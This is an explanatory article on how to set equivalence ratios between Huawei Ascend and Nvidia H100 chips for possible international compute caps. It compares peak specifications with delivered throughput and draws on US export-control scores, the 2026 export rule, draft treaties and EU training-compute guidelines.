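# Peak specifications or delivered throughput: how to set equivalence between Huawei Ascend and Nvidia AI chips

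## What is being compared: peak performance and delivered throughput

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia is the largest maker of these chips, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, is the leading designer of them in China. Developers use both families to train and run large language models, but an Ascend chip and an Nvidia chip do different amounts of work per second. An equivalence ratio expresses this difference as the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that one chip of another type counts as.

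Governments would need such a ratio if they agreed to cap AI computing power. A cap on the number of chips would not work, because chips differ too much in performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million chips, or roughly one Ascend for every four Nvidia chips. In H100 equivalents, the same estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Under a cap on chip numbers, a party could also gain computing power by replacing old chips with new ones. The cap would therefore have to be in units of computing power, with an exchange rate for each type of chip.

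The computing-power futures that the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced in May 2026 also require an equivalence between chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their unit as one H100 running for one hour, with preset coefficients that convert other chips into H100s. Buyers and sellers who dislike a coefficient can stay out of that market, but a state under a cap would be bound by its coefficients.

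No agreement to cap AI computing power exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement concerns the quantity of chips. There are, however, a few private proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It), the definitions clause of a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the threshold for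 the clusters it covers at the capacity of 16 H100s. The number of Ascend chips equivalent to 16 H100s depends on what one measures.

### Peak performance

Peak performance is the maximum number of arithmetic operations per second a chip could do in a stated number format, if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. It equals the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each unit completes per cycle, times the number of cycles per second. The chip's design fixes all three, so the result is the same for every owner and every program. The usual unit is the TFLOPS, a trillion floating-point operations per second. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

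The number format belongs in the definition because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the gain differs between chips. Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, both newer than the H100, are an example. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS for the B300 version that Beam's developers used. *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators, lists 547 TFLOPS for the fastest 950DT, so the B300's peak is about 4 times as high. In FP4, a 4-bit format, Epoch AI gives 13.5 PFLOPS for the B300 and 2 for the 950DT, a factor of nearly 7. A ratio of peaks therefore means little without the format. The figures below are for BF16 or for FP16, another 16-bit format, which runs at the same speed on these chips.

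Peak figures also differ in whether they assume sparsity, a mode in which the hardware skips numbers that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS in BF16, but explains in a footnote on an early datasheet that such figures assume sparsity and that the chip reaches half as much without it (NVIDIA, 2024). The dense figure, which counts every multiplication, is 989 TFLOPS. Most training does not use sparsity. Comparing the H100's sparse figure with a dense figure for the Ascend would halve the Ascend's ratio to the H100.

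*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei keynote speech, gives a peak of up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 781 TFLOPS per chip. The 910C was Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which relies on SemiAnalysis, gives 780 dense BF16 TFLOPS. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9 TFLOPS for each of the chip's two silicon dies, or 758 in total, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800. Across these figures, the ratio of the 910C's peak to the H100's varies only from 0.77 to 0.81.

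People who add up large stocks of chips usually count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, usually calculated from peak performance. Article II of the draft treaty uses this method and sets one H100e at 990 TFLOPS in FP16. Epoch AI also works from peak figures, using a score from US export rules called Total Processing Performance. It cautions that this is an on-paper comparison, which leaves out memory, software and the characteristics of the workload.

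### Delivered throughput and utilization

Delivered throughput is the useful work a chip does per second on a real workload. For a language model, the unit of work can be tokens (words or pieces of words) or the arithmetic operations those tokens require. Unlike peak performance, delivered throughput depends on the program and the data center as well as the chip.

The gap between peak performance and delivered throughput can be wide, and it varies by manufacturer. Li and colleagues, who work at a Shanghai company developing its own metering system, rated several chips twice, once by projecting from datasheets and once by calibration. The two ratings differ by about 31% for Huawei's older Ascend 910B and by 74% for the MI300X, a chip from the American company AMD. These percentages deserve little weight as measurements, because the company has a product to justify and has not made its calibration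 reproducible. They do show how much a chip's rating can change with the method used.

The standard way to relate throughput to peak is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU: the arithmetic a model needs per second of training, divided by the peak performance of the chips used. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) credits the calculation to the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. In the form that *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses, it reads:

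MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

The number of operations per token depends mainly on the size of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the common approximation of six operations per parameter, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more operations each. Long texts require additional operations for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. If a model activates only some of its parameters for a given token, only those count.

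The numerator of MFU counts only the operations that the model needs. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which keeps the arithmetic units busy without advancing the training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes this recomputation, as the definition of MFU requires. For similar reasons, a chip's activity monitor can show a busy processor while MFU is low.

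MFU can be calculated for any make of accelerator. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark that handles both Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, divides by the BF16 peak of the chip declared for each run. Every utilization figure therefore depends on a peak figure. An MFU of 40% means twice as much throughput if the peak is 1,979 TFLOPS as it does if the peak is 989, so a reader who wants to recover delivered throughput from a published MFU has to know which peak the developers used.

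The same formula also applies to running a finished model, which takes fewer operations per token. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports 76% utilization on 64 Google TPUs that were reading input text in large batches, a very favorable case. For training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above 40%.

### Why chips run below their peak

Before a processor can compute with a model's parameters, it has to fetch them from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix multiplication on an early Ascend chip, divides peak performance by memory bandwidth to find how many operations a program must do per byte fetched to avoid waiting for memory. For the H100, that is 989 TFLOPS divided by 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. For the Ascend 910C, using the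 3.2 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reports, it is about 244.

A language model writing an answer for a single user does far too few operations per byte read from memory to keep an H100 near its peak. At 16 bits, each parameter occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per new token, which is one operation per byte. An H100 would therefore run at about a third of one percent of its peak, however good the software. Serving many users at once raises this share a great deal, because the chip can fetch the parameters once for all of them. Training also processes many tokens together, so it depends more on arithmetic speed.

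Large training runs also spread one model over many chips, which must exchange results before any of them can continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates the overhead of one common way of dividing the work at 10–15% on 64 chips. When developers split the model into four successive stages, each on its own chips, the later stages wait at the start of a batch for the first results to reach them, and wait again at the end while the earlier stages finish computing their parameter updates. This idle time adds another 15–25% of overhead. Scattering a job at random on a 512-chip cluster can also make it two to three times slower, because its messages crowd the same network links.

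Delivered throughput also depends on the software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. If it cuts the matrices into blocks that do not fit the chip's arithmetic units, some of the units stay idle, and if it splits a calculation into too many small steps, the chip loses time starting and stopping. The software above the kernels can matter even more. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) ran an audio model on one H100, first with a plain program that handled requests one at a time and then with a serving program that handles many together. Output rose from 53 to 5,695 tokens per second, and MFU from about 0.1% to about 10%, although the chip's peak performance was the same in both tests. No large operator would accept the first program's performance, so an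 engineering team should not expect a 108-fold gain from tuning.

Faults reduce throughput further. Chips overheat and slow down, or they fail, and a training run that stops has to restart from a saved copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts utilization at 21% while training ran steadily and at 18% when the average includes the warm-up after restarts, so restarts reduced this run's throughput by about a seventh. Interruptions in the supply of training data reduce output in the same way as hardware faults.

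### From one ratio to the other

Delivered throughput, counted in operations, is peak performance times utilization. Dividing the Ascend's figure by the Nvidia chip's gives the identity on which the choice between the two measures turns:

delivered equivalence ratio = (Ascend peak / Nvidia peak) × (Ascend utilization / Nvidia utilization)

The first factor is the peak-based equivalence ratio, and the second is the utilization ratio. The two proposals differ only in how they set the utilization ratio. A rule based on peak performance sets it to 1 for every chip, while a rule based on delivered throughput uses a measured value.

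The calculation below compares one Ascend 910C with one H100. The utilizations of 30% and 40% are assumed round numbers, chosen to show the arithmetic. The last row converts the result into tokens for a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, which needs about 60 billion operations per training token.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, dense BF16 (TFLOPS) | 780 | 989 | 0.79 |
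| Utilization (assumed) | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Delivered throughput (TFLOPS) | 234 | 396 | 0.59 |
| Training tokens per second | 3,900 | 6,600 | 0.59 |

An Ascend 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 by peak performance and 0.59 by delivered throughput. A cluster of 910Cs would therefore exceed a threshold of 16 H100s, like the one in the draft treaty, at 21 chips by peak performance and at 28 by delivered throughput.

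The two utilizations affect the result only through their ratio. If the Ascend ran at 15% and the H100 at 20%, both chips would do half as much work and the ratio of their throughputs would still be 0.59. If both reached 40%, peak performance and delivered throughput would give the same ratio between the chips. The utilization ratio can also exceed 1. If the assumed figures were reversed, with 40% for the Ascend and 30% for the H100, one Ascend would count as 1.05 H100s.

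The identity holds only if both utilizations come from the same workload and each is calculated using the peak figure given for that chip in the first factor. The Nvidia chip must also be the H100 throughout. The 21% from the *Beam Model Technical Report* can't be used here because it is for the B300, whose peak is more than twice the H100's.

The utilization ratio reflects hardware as well as software. The 910C has 79% of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput but about 96% of its memory bandwidth. On work limited only by memory bandwidth, equally good software on both chips would give a delivered ratio close to 0.96 and a utilization ratio of about 1.2.

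### CUDA and CANN

The two families differ most in the maturity of their software. Programs use Nvidia chips through CUDA, a software layer that Nvidia released in 2007 and has since expanded with large libraries of tuned kernels. Most developers now write in PyTorch, a general machine learning framework that calls CUDA in the background. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer who switches to another company's chips usually has to rewrite large parts of the code and find substitutes for the libraries.

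Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It has its own driver, runtime and libraries, and connects to PyTorch through an adapter. Accounts of its quality conflict. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a Huawei paper, claims near-peak performance with minimal changes to existing code. McMahon quotes a Huawei researcher who found that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use", and an intern who needed Huawei's engineers to solve some problems. These anecdotes date from 2025 or earlier, and CANN has changed since. Xu promised to publish most of its source code by the end of 2025, and *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), a short news item from February, reports that Huawei has done so. Epoch AI still judges CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects real Ascend performance to fall short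 of the H100-equivalent figures. It also thinks Huawei could catch up as Chinese laboratories run more of their work on Ascend and expose the bottlenecks.

The dispute over the exchange rate starts from this difference. A ratio of peaks counts arithmetic that CANN may not yet be able to extract from an Ascend chip. An H100 is also counted at its peak, but its owner gets more work done for the same counted performance. A ratio of delivered throughputs would correct for that. But delivered throughput depends on programs and operating conditions that the chip's owner controls and an inspector would find hard to check. If chips count for less when they run slowly, their owner has a reason to show less throughput than they can deliver.

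## How export rules and treaty drafts rate chips

Since 1991, American officials have used three scores to decide which computers and chips need an export license, each starting from a calculated peak. They began with Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) in 2006, and introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP) for AI chips in 2023. The government also considered measured benchmarks but did not use them, for reasons given in documents from 2000 and 2006.

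### The first score and the benchmark alternative

CTP rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Machines above a set threshold needed a license for export to countries such as Russia and China. In August 2000 the President raised that threshold to 28,000 MTOPS, but by then experts in government and industry considered the measure obsolete. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the score depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that delivered systems' performance varied by a factor of two relative to the calculated score.

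An advisory committee to the Commerce Department looked at three replacements. Officials could count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could measure power consumption relative to the size of the box, but two equally fast computers might then get different scores. Or they could use a benchmark such as Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large system of linear equations. The committee called Linpack an accepted industry standard, but its result changed with the operating system, and an exporter might not know which one the buyer would run. Company representatives told GAO that the industry would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers could get around any benchmark the government chose. The committee still suggested studying the idea further.

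The operating-system problem would return with Ascend chips, because their benchmark results depend on the version of CANN, Huawei's software for running them. It would be worse under a cap, because the capped state would choose the software for the test, whereas an exporter in 2000 just didn't know what software the buyer would use.

Some experts favored another measured standard, the Top500 list of the world's most powerful computers. They liked that it uses a public test that others can repeat. But unlike most owners of computers on the list, the owner of a chip under a cap would want a low rank.

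### Adjusted Peak Performance: a peak with a correction factor

In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy carried out an assessment that included benchmark tests. The following year the United States and Japan proposed a new formula, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, put the formula into American law with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). By then the CTP threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times its 2000 level, according to a bureau report from that year.

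One of CTP's faults was that it counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become very good at these because they are useful for video and sound, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that CTP overstated their value for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

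R is each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which can apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new licensing threshold was 0.75 WT.

Officials based the weights on measurements of how much of its peak each kind of machine reached on Linpack and on applications that mattered to national security. Vector machines came close to their peak, and the others reached about a third as much, although the bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation. APP therefore multiplies each peak by an assumed utilization, which is three times as high for vector machines as for the others.

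Two examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show the effect of weighting. Each vector processor in the Cray X1E, a supercomputer, completes 16 operations per cycle at 1.13 billion cycles per second, for a peak of about 0.018 teraflops. An AMD Opteron, an ordinary server processor, completes 2 operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 0.0052 teraflops. The Cray processor counts as 3.5 Opterons by peak alone and as more than 10 after weighting.

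APP is therefore a precedent for an exchange rate that corrects for utilization without testing each machine. But its correction depends on hardware. The rules define a vector processor by its built-in instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight registers of a certain length, so an official can assign the weight from technical documents. The gap between Ascend and Nvidia chips comes partly from software, which a list of hardware features doesn't capture and which can improve after the parties have fixed the weight.

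The guide also explains that the government wanted a calculated score because a rating for export control had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number for each computer. Exporters could usually work out APP from published sales literature, without running benchmarks. The officials noted that better compilers and tuning can double an application's speed, and that no simple metric could account for this. They described the score as a "not to exceed" value, meaning a ceiling on what the computer could do.

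Peak specifications suit export control because the exporting government worries about the most a buyer could get out of a machine. They also suit a cap meant to limit the worst case. But an equivalence ratio also divides an allowance between two parties, and peak specifications do that fairly only if both parties' chips fall short of their peaks by the same proportion.

A peak rating depends on rules about which capacity to count. Some manufacturers sold computers that would run faster after the customer paid an extra fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security rated these machines as shipped and recalculated the score if the maker later unlocked the extra speed. GAO reported that some critics of the older system wanted to rate every computer at the highest performance its owner could reach by adding processors. A treaty would have to settle whether to rate chips with disabled arithmetic units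 or reduced clock speeds as shipped or at the performance they could reach if those limits were removed. Finding the true figure for an Ascend chip is a separate problem that depends on documents and physical evidence.

### Total Processing Performance

The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. As Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* explains, the department set performance thresholds so that the rule would cover the whole industry and not only companies such as Nvidia and AMD. APP would have been a poor choice, because a chip that cannot process 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it trains a language model. In October 2023 the department introduced TPP:

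TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the inputs

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, without sparsity. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the factor of 2 in the TPP formula converts it into ordinary operations. At peak, an H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 TFLOPS. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

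TPP counts operations on the short numbers that APP excluded, but multiplies the peak speed by the numbers' length in bits. If a chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, its score stays the same. The H100's peak speed almost exactly doubles when the length halves to 8 bits, where its peak of 1,979 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 15,832. For other chips, the score depends on the format. The table applies the formula to the peak figures for four chips.

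| Chip | Format | Peak (TFLOPS) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 990 | 15,840 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 780 | 12,480 | 0.79 |
| Ascend 950DT | 16-bit | 547 | 8,752 | 0.55 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4-bit | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia B300 | 16-bit | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

Rating chips by 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raises the B300's rating by half and slightly lowers the 950DT's. Nvidia gave the B300 much more 4-bit capacity, which is useful mainly for running trained models. An agreement that rated chips by 16-bit arithmetic would not count that capacity.

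Manufacturers of AI accelerators publish the figures needed to calculate TPP. But makers of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, seldom report operations per second in the form the rules use, according to *A Growing Yard*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The paper recommends that the government publish guidance on the calculation. A cap that included CPUs would need the same guidance.

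### The January 2026 rule on exports to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased exports of some chips to China and Macau. Before January 2026, officials presumed they would deny a license. Under the revised rule, they consider applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is about 1.3 times the H100's TPP, and the bandwidth limit is almost twice the H100's bandwidth.

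Regulators recognized that arithmetic speed alone describes an AI chip badly, so they added a second limit, on bandwidth, without combining the two into one score. Separate limits work for a license, because a chip is either below both or it isn't. A cap would need a way to compare a chip with more arithmetic speed to one with more bandwidth, which separate limits don't provide.

The rule also caps the total TPP of a product that a company ships to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States. Because both totals are for the same chip, half the TPP means half the number of chips, and there is no conversion to dispute.

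Every shipment must undergo independent testing in the United States. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the purpose as verifying the product's "performance and security". The rule specifically requires the laboratory to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, bandwidth of connections to other devices, and capacity of the memory in its package do not exceed the figures in the license application. The laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch. The rule does not prescribe any AI workload or set a required throughput.

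The laboratory therefore checks specifications to catch chips that are better than their exporters claim. A speed test can disprove a claim but cannot confirm it, because measured speed is only a lower limit on peak performance. If a chip sold as a 900-TFLOPS device completes 950 trillion operations per second, the claim is false. If it completes 700 trillion, the claim may be true, or the program may have used the chip too poorly to reveal a higher peak. To confirm an upper limit, the laboratory also needs evidence about the number of arithmetic units and their clock speed.

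A cap would create the same incentive to understate performance, but the rule's testing arrangement would be hard to copy. The rule requires a laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no Chinese control or financial stake in the transaction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can withdraw the laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. That may satisfy the American government about American products, but China would be unlikely to accept such a laboratory's rating of Ascend chips in an agreement between equals. The United States would likewise object to a Chinese laboratory.

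### Two treaty drafts and the word "effective"

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, also use the peak-based approach in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid concentrations of more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet political will for such an agreement.

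The treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the more detailed definition of an H100-equivalent, which is 990 TFLOPS in FP16 "or" a TPP of 15,840. The two measures agree for the H100 but not for the B300. As the table shows, a cluster of B300s would pass the threshold at eight chips by the FP16 measure and at five by TPP, if the TPP score uses 4-bit arithmetic. The 2006 guide to APP handled a similar case by rating a computer in whichever mode gave the highest score, and the treaty could adopt the same rule.

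A second ambiguity is whether capacity means peak performance or delivered throughput. Article II applies to any set of chips with an "aggregate effective computing capacity" above 16 H100-equivalents. Effective capacity ordinarily means what a system can achieve in practice, so a government with weak software could argue that its chips have little of it. At the utilizations assumed in the earlier example, that reading would let the government keep 27 Ascend 910Cs together without monitoring instead of 20.

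The rest of the clause suggests that it means peak performance. It rates 16 H100s at 253,440 TPP, the sum of their individual scores of 15,840, with no adjustment for utilization. "Effective" may mean only that the chips work together, since the clause covers chips in one place, chips with fast connections between them, and chips that share a workload. The drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the word.

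The list of examples does not show whether equivalence means peak specifications or delivered throughput. It includes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which holds 384 Ascend 910Cs and has the peak performance of about 300 H100s. Even if poor software reduced each chip to a tenth of its peak-based value, the system would count as about 30 H100s, well above the threshold. The two measures give different results only for small clusters and for the national totals that a cap would limit.

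A good reason to set a threshold of this kind in peak performance is that better software cannot raise a chip's peak. Sixteen H100s running at their full 16-bit peak would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, however good their software, as long as the work stays in 16-bit arithmetic. If the threshold instead allowed 27 Ascend 910Cs because poor software kept them below their peak, and later software let them reach it, they could do the same work in 18 months. A threshold in delivered throughput loses some of its protection whenever the software improves, unless the parties re-rate the chips in time.

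### Why the European Union can use utilization

The European Union regulates AI models according to the amount of computation that went into training them, and there utilization has a place in the official method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers how to estimate that amount. One of the two methods starts from the hardware:

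C = N × L × H × U

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip and U the average utilization. In one worked example, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 989 TFLOPS and an assumed utilization of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

The other method estimates operations from the size of the model and its training data, without using hardware figures. For a typical large language model, it uses the approximation given earlier of six operations per parameter for each training token. Dividing the result by N × L × H gives the utilization, which provides a check on the first method. A developer that claimed an implausibly low utilization to stay under a threshold would also have to misreport the size of the model or of its training data.

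The formula works because it applies to a particular training run. After the run, the developer knows which chips it used, for how long and on what model, and can get the utilization from its records. The European Commission also accepts an expected utilization, since a developer may have to make its estimate before training ends, but that figure still refers to a specific plan. By contrast, the owner of a chip under a treaty cap may train some models and serve others over several years, with software that does not exist when the parties agree on the ratio. The utilization written into the treaty would have to represent all of those uses.

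The European Commission allows an error of 30% in the estimate, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model is roughly above or below a threshold. That is too much error for an equivalence ratio, which divides one throughput by another. If the two throughputs could each be off by up to 30% in opposite directions, the true ratio might be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86 times the stated one. An Ascend 910C with a stated delivered ratio of 0.59 could then be equivalent to anywhere from 0.32 to 1.10 H100s. Shared errors would cancel, and careful tests should do better than 30%, but the ratio is still more sensitive to error than either estimate alone.

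Unlike TPP, the guidelines also count an operation the same at any precision. A developer that doubles its speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore reaches a training threshold in half the time, although the chip's TPP does not change. An agreement that limited both chips and training runs would have to keep the two methods of counting separate.

### Adding up production on paper

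For its 2026 totals of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, Epoch AI rates each chip by dividing its dense 8-bit peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so for this chip it compares 16-bit peaks. Huawei's total can be rebuilt from the estimated production of each model:

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
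|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All three | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same processor and get the same rating, although the 950DT has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the 950PR has 1.6. Huawei built the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs mostly arithmetic, and saved its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. A state would have good reason to prefer the 950DT if both chips counted equally against its allowance.

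The choice of specification also changes how Huawei compares with Nvidia. In a separate scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can obtain high-bandwidth memory only from Chinese manufacturers. Based on published specifications alone, Nvidia's 2026 output would then be nearly 200 times Huawei's by peak arithmetic but 71 times by memory bandwidth, so Huawei's share is almost three times as large by the second measure.

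Epoch AI cautions that these totals are on-paper figures, but the shortfall in practice hardly matters for its purpose because Nvidia would be far ahead either way. With the utilization ratio of 0.75 from the earlier example, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to 660,000, and its output would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 2.9%.

The same correction would matter a great deal under a cap. Suppose an agreement allowed China one million H100-equivalents, and China filled it with Huawei's 2026 mix of chips. A ratio based on peak specifications would permit about 1.7 million chips, and one based on delivered throughput, with the same 0.75 correction, would permit about 2.3 million. The difference is more than a third of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

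## Documents and physical inspection: finding the peak performance of an Ascend chip

Published figures only partly establish an Ascend chip's peak performance. Peaks published for chips sold as the 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, and an outsider has to work out how many cores a particular chip has, how fast they run and which operations the published figure includes. This weakens part of the appeal of a peak-based ratio, which is that anyone should be able to look up a chip's peak.

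### What Huawei publishes

Huawei's keynote speeches give round numbers. In 2025 Xu announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format, and 2 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic for both versions of the Ascend 950, but gave no core counts or clock speeds. For the 2026 keynote, Lockwood, who maintains a reference page on Ascend, lists totals for a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. These work out to 1.95 PFLOPS per chip in FP8, close to the 2 PFLOPS that Xu had promised. Plans for unreleased chips can still change a lot. Huawei has split the 960 into two versions, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that one has twice the 4-bit performance that was expected.

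The company's white paper on the Ascend 950 architecture is more precise. In Lockwood's summary, the full chip has 36 cores, each with one unit for matrix multiplication and two vector units for operations on rows of numbers. Huawei also sells versions with 32 and 28 cores, and the white paper gives their peaks to three or four digits. The summary does not give a clock speed. Huawei's product pages give totals for whole servers, which a reader can divide by the number of chips. On the page for its Atlas 650E server, Huawei says that actual tests may deviate from the theoretical performance by less than 1%, but does not describe the tests.

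Outsiders had to guess a chip's peak performance where Huawei published little about it. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* put the 910C's BF16 peak at about 60% of the H100's, while noting that details were unavailable. Huawei's own total for 384 chips implies 79% of the H100's peak. An agreement based on the outside estimate would have counted each 910C at about three-quarters of its proper value.

Huawei wrote its documents to sell chips, so it had good reason to state a high peak, but under a cap it would want to state a low one. Documents from before an agreement would therefore be better evidence than later ones, if someone had kept copies. CSET studied the first two generations of the 910 series using technical documentation for the chips and for more than 20 servers that contain them. It found that the documentation first listed 50 cores for the fastest 910C, but later versions listed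 only 24.

### Deriving the peak of a 910B

For an Ascend chip, the peak formula given earlier becomes:

peak performance = cores × operations per core per cycle × clock speed

The number of operations per cycle depends mainly on the size of the matrix unit. According to TechInsights, each core of the original Ascend 910 has 4,096 units that do one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, or 8,192 operations when the multiplication and addition are counted separately. CSET uses 8,704 for the second-generation 910B. The additional 512 presumably come from the two vector units in each core.

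*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a 910B with 24 cores and a peak of 376 TFLOPS. The formula gives the same result at a clock speed of 1.8 GHz (24 × 8,704 × 1.8 billion cycles per second is 376 trillion). *ASCSPMM* (Li, Li et al., 2026) lists a lower peak of 313 TFLOPS for the 910B3 version, and *Ascend-SpMM* (Wang, Shao et al., 2027) lists 280 TFLOPS for the 20-core chip in Huawei's Atlas 800I A2 server. The table also includes the fastest version that CSET found and gives the clock speed calculated from each peak.

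| Chip | Cores | Published peak (TFLOPS) | Implied clock (GHz) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1, original version | 25 | 400 | 1.84 | 0.40 |
| 910B, version not stated | 24 | 376 | 1.80 | 0.38 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 313 | 1.80 | 0.32 |
| Atlas 800I A2 chip | 20 | 280 | 1.61 | 0.28 |

The 24-core chip and the 910B3 have the same clock speed once an apparent error in Huawei's documentation is corrected. The documentation gives the 910B3 a clock of 1.65 GHz, at which 20 cores would reach 287 TFLOPS, not 313. CSET concluded that the true clock is 1.8 GHz. *SGEMM-cube* supports the correction. It lists the same chip with 20 cores at 1.8 GHz and a 32-bit peak of 73.73 TFLOPS, which matches 20 cores × 2,048 operations per cycle × 1.8 billion cycles per second. At 1.65 GHz, each core would need to perform about 2,234 operations per cycle to reach that peak, which is implausible for hardware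 built in powers of two.

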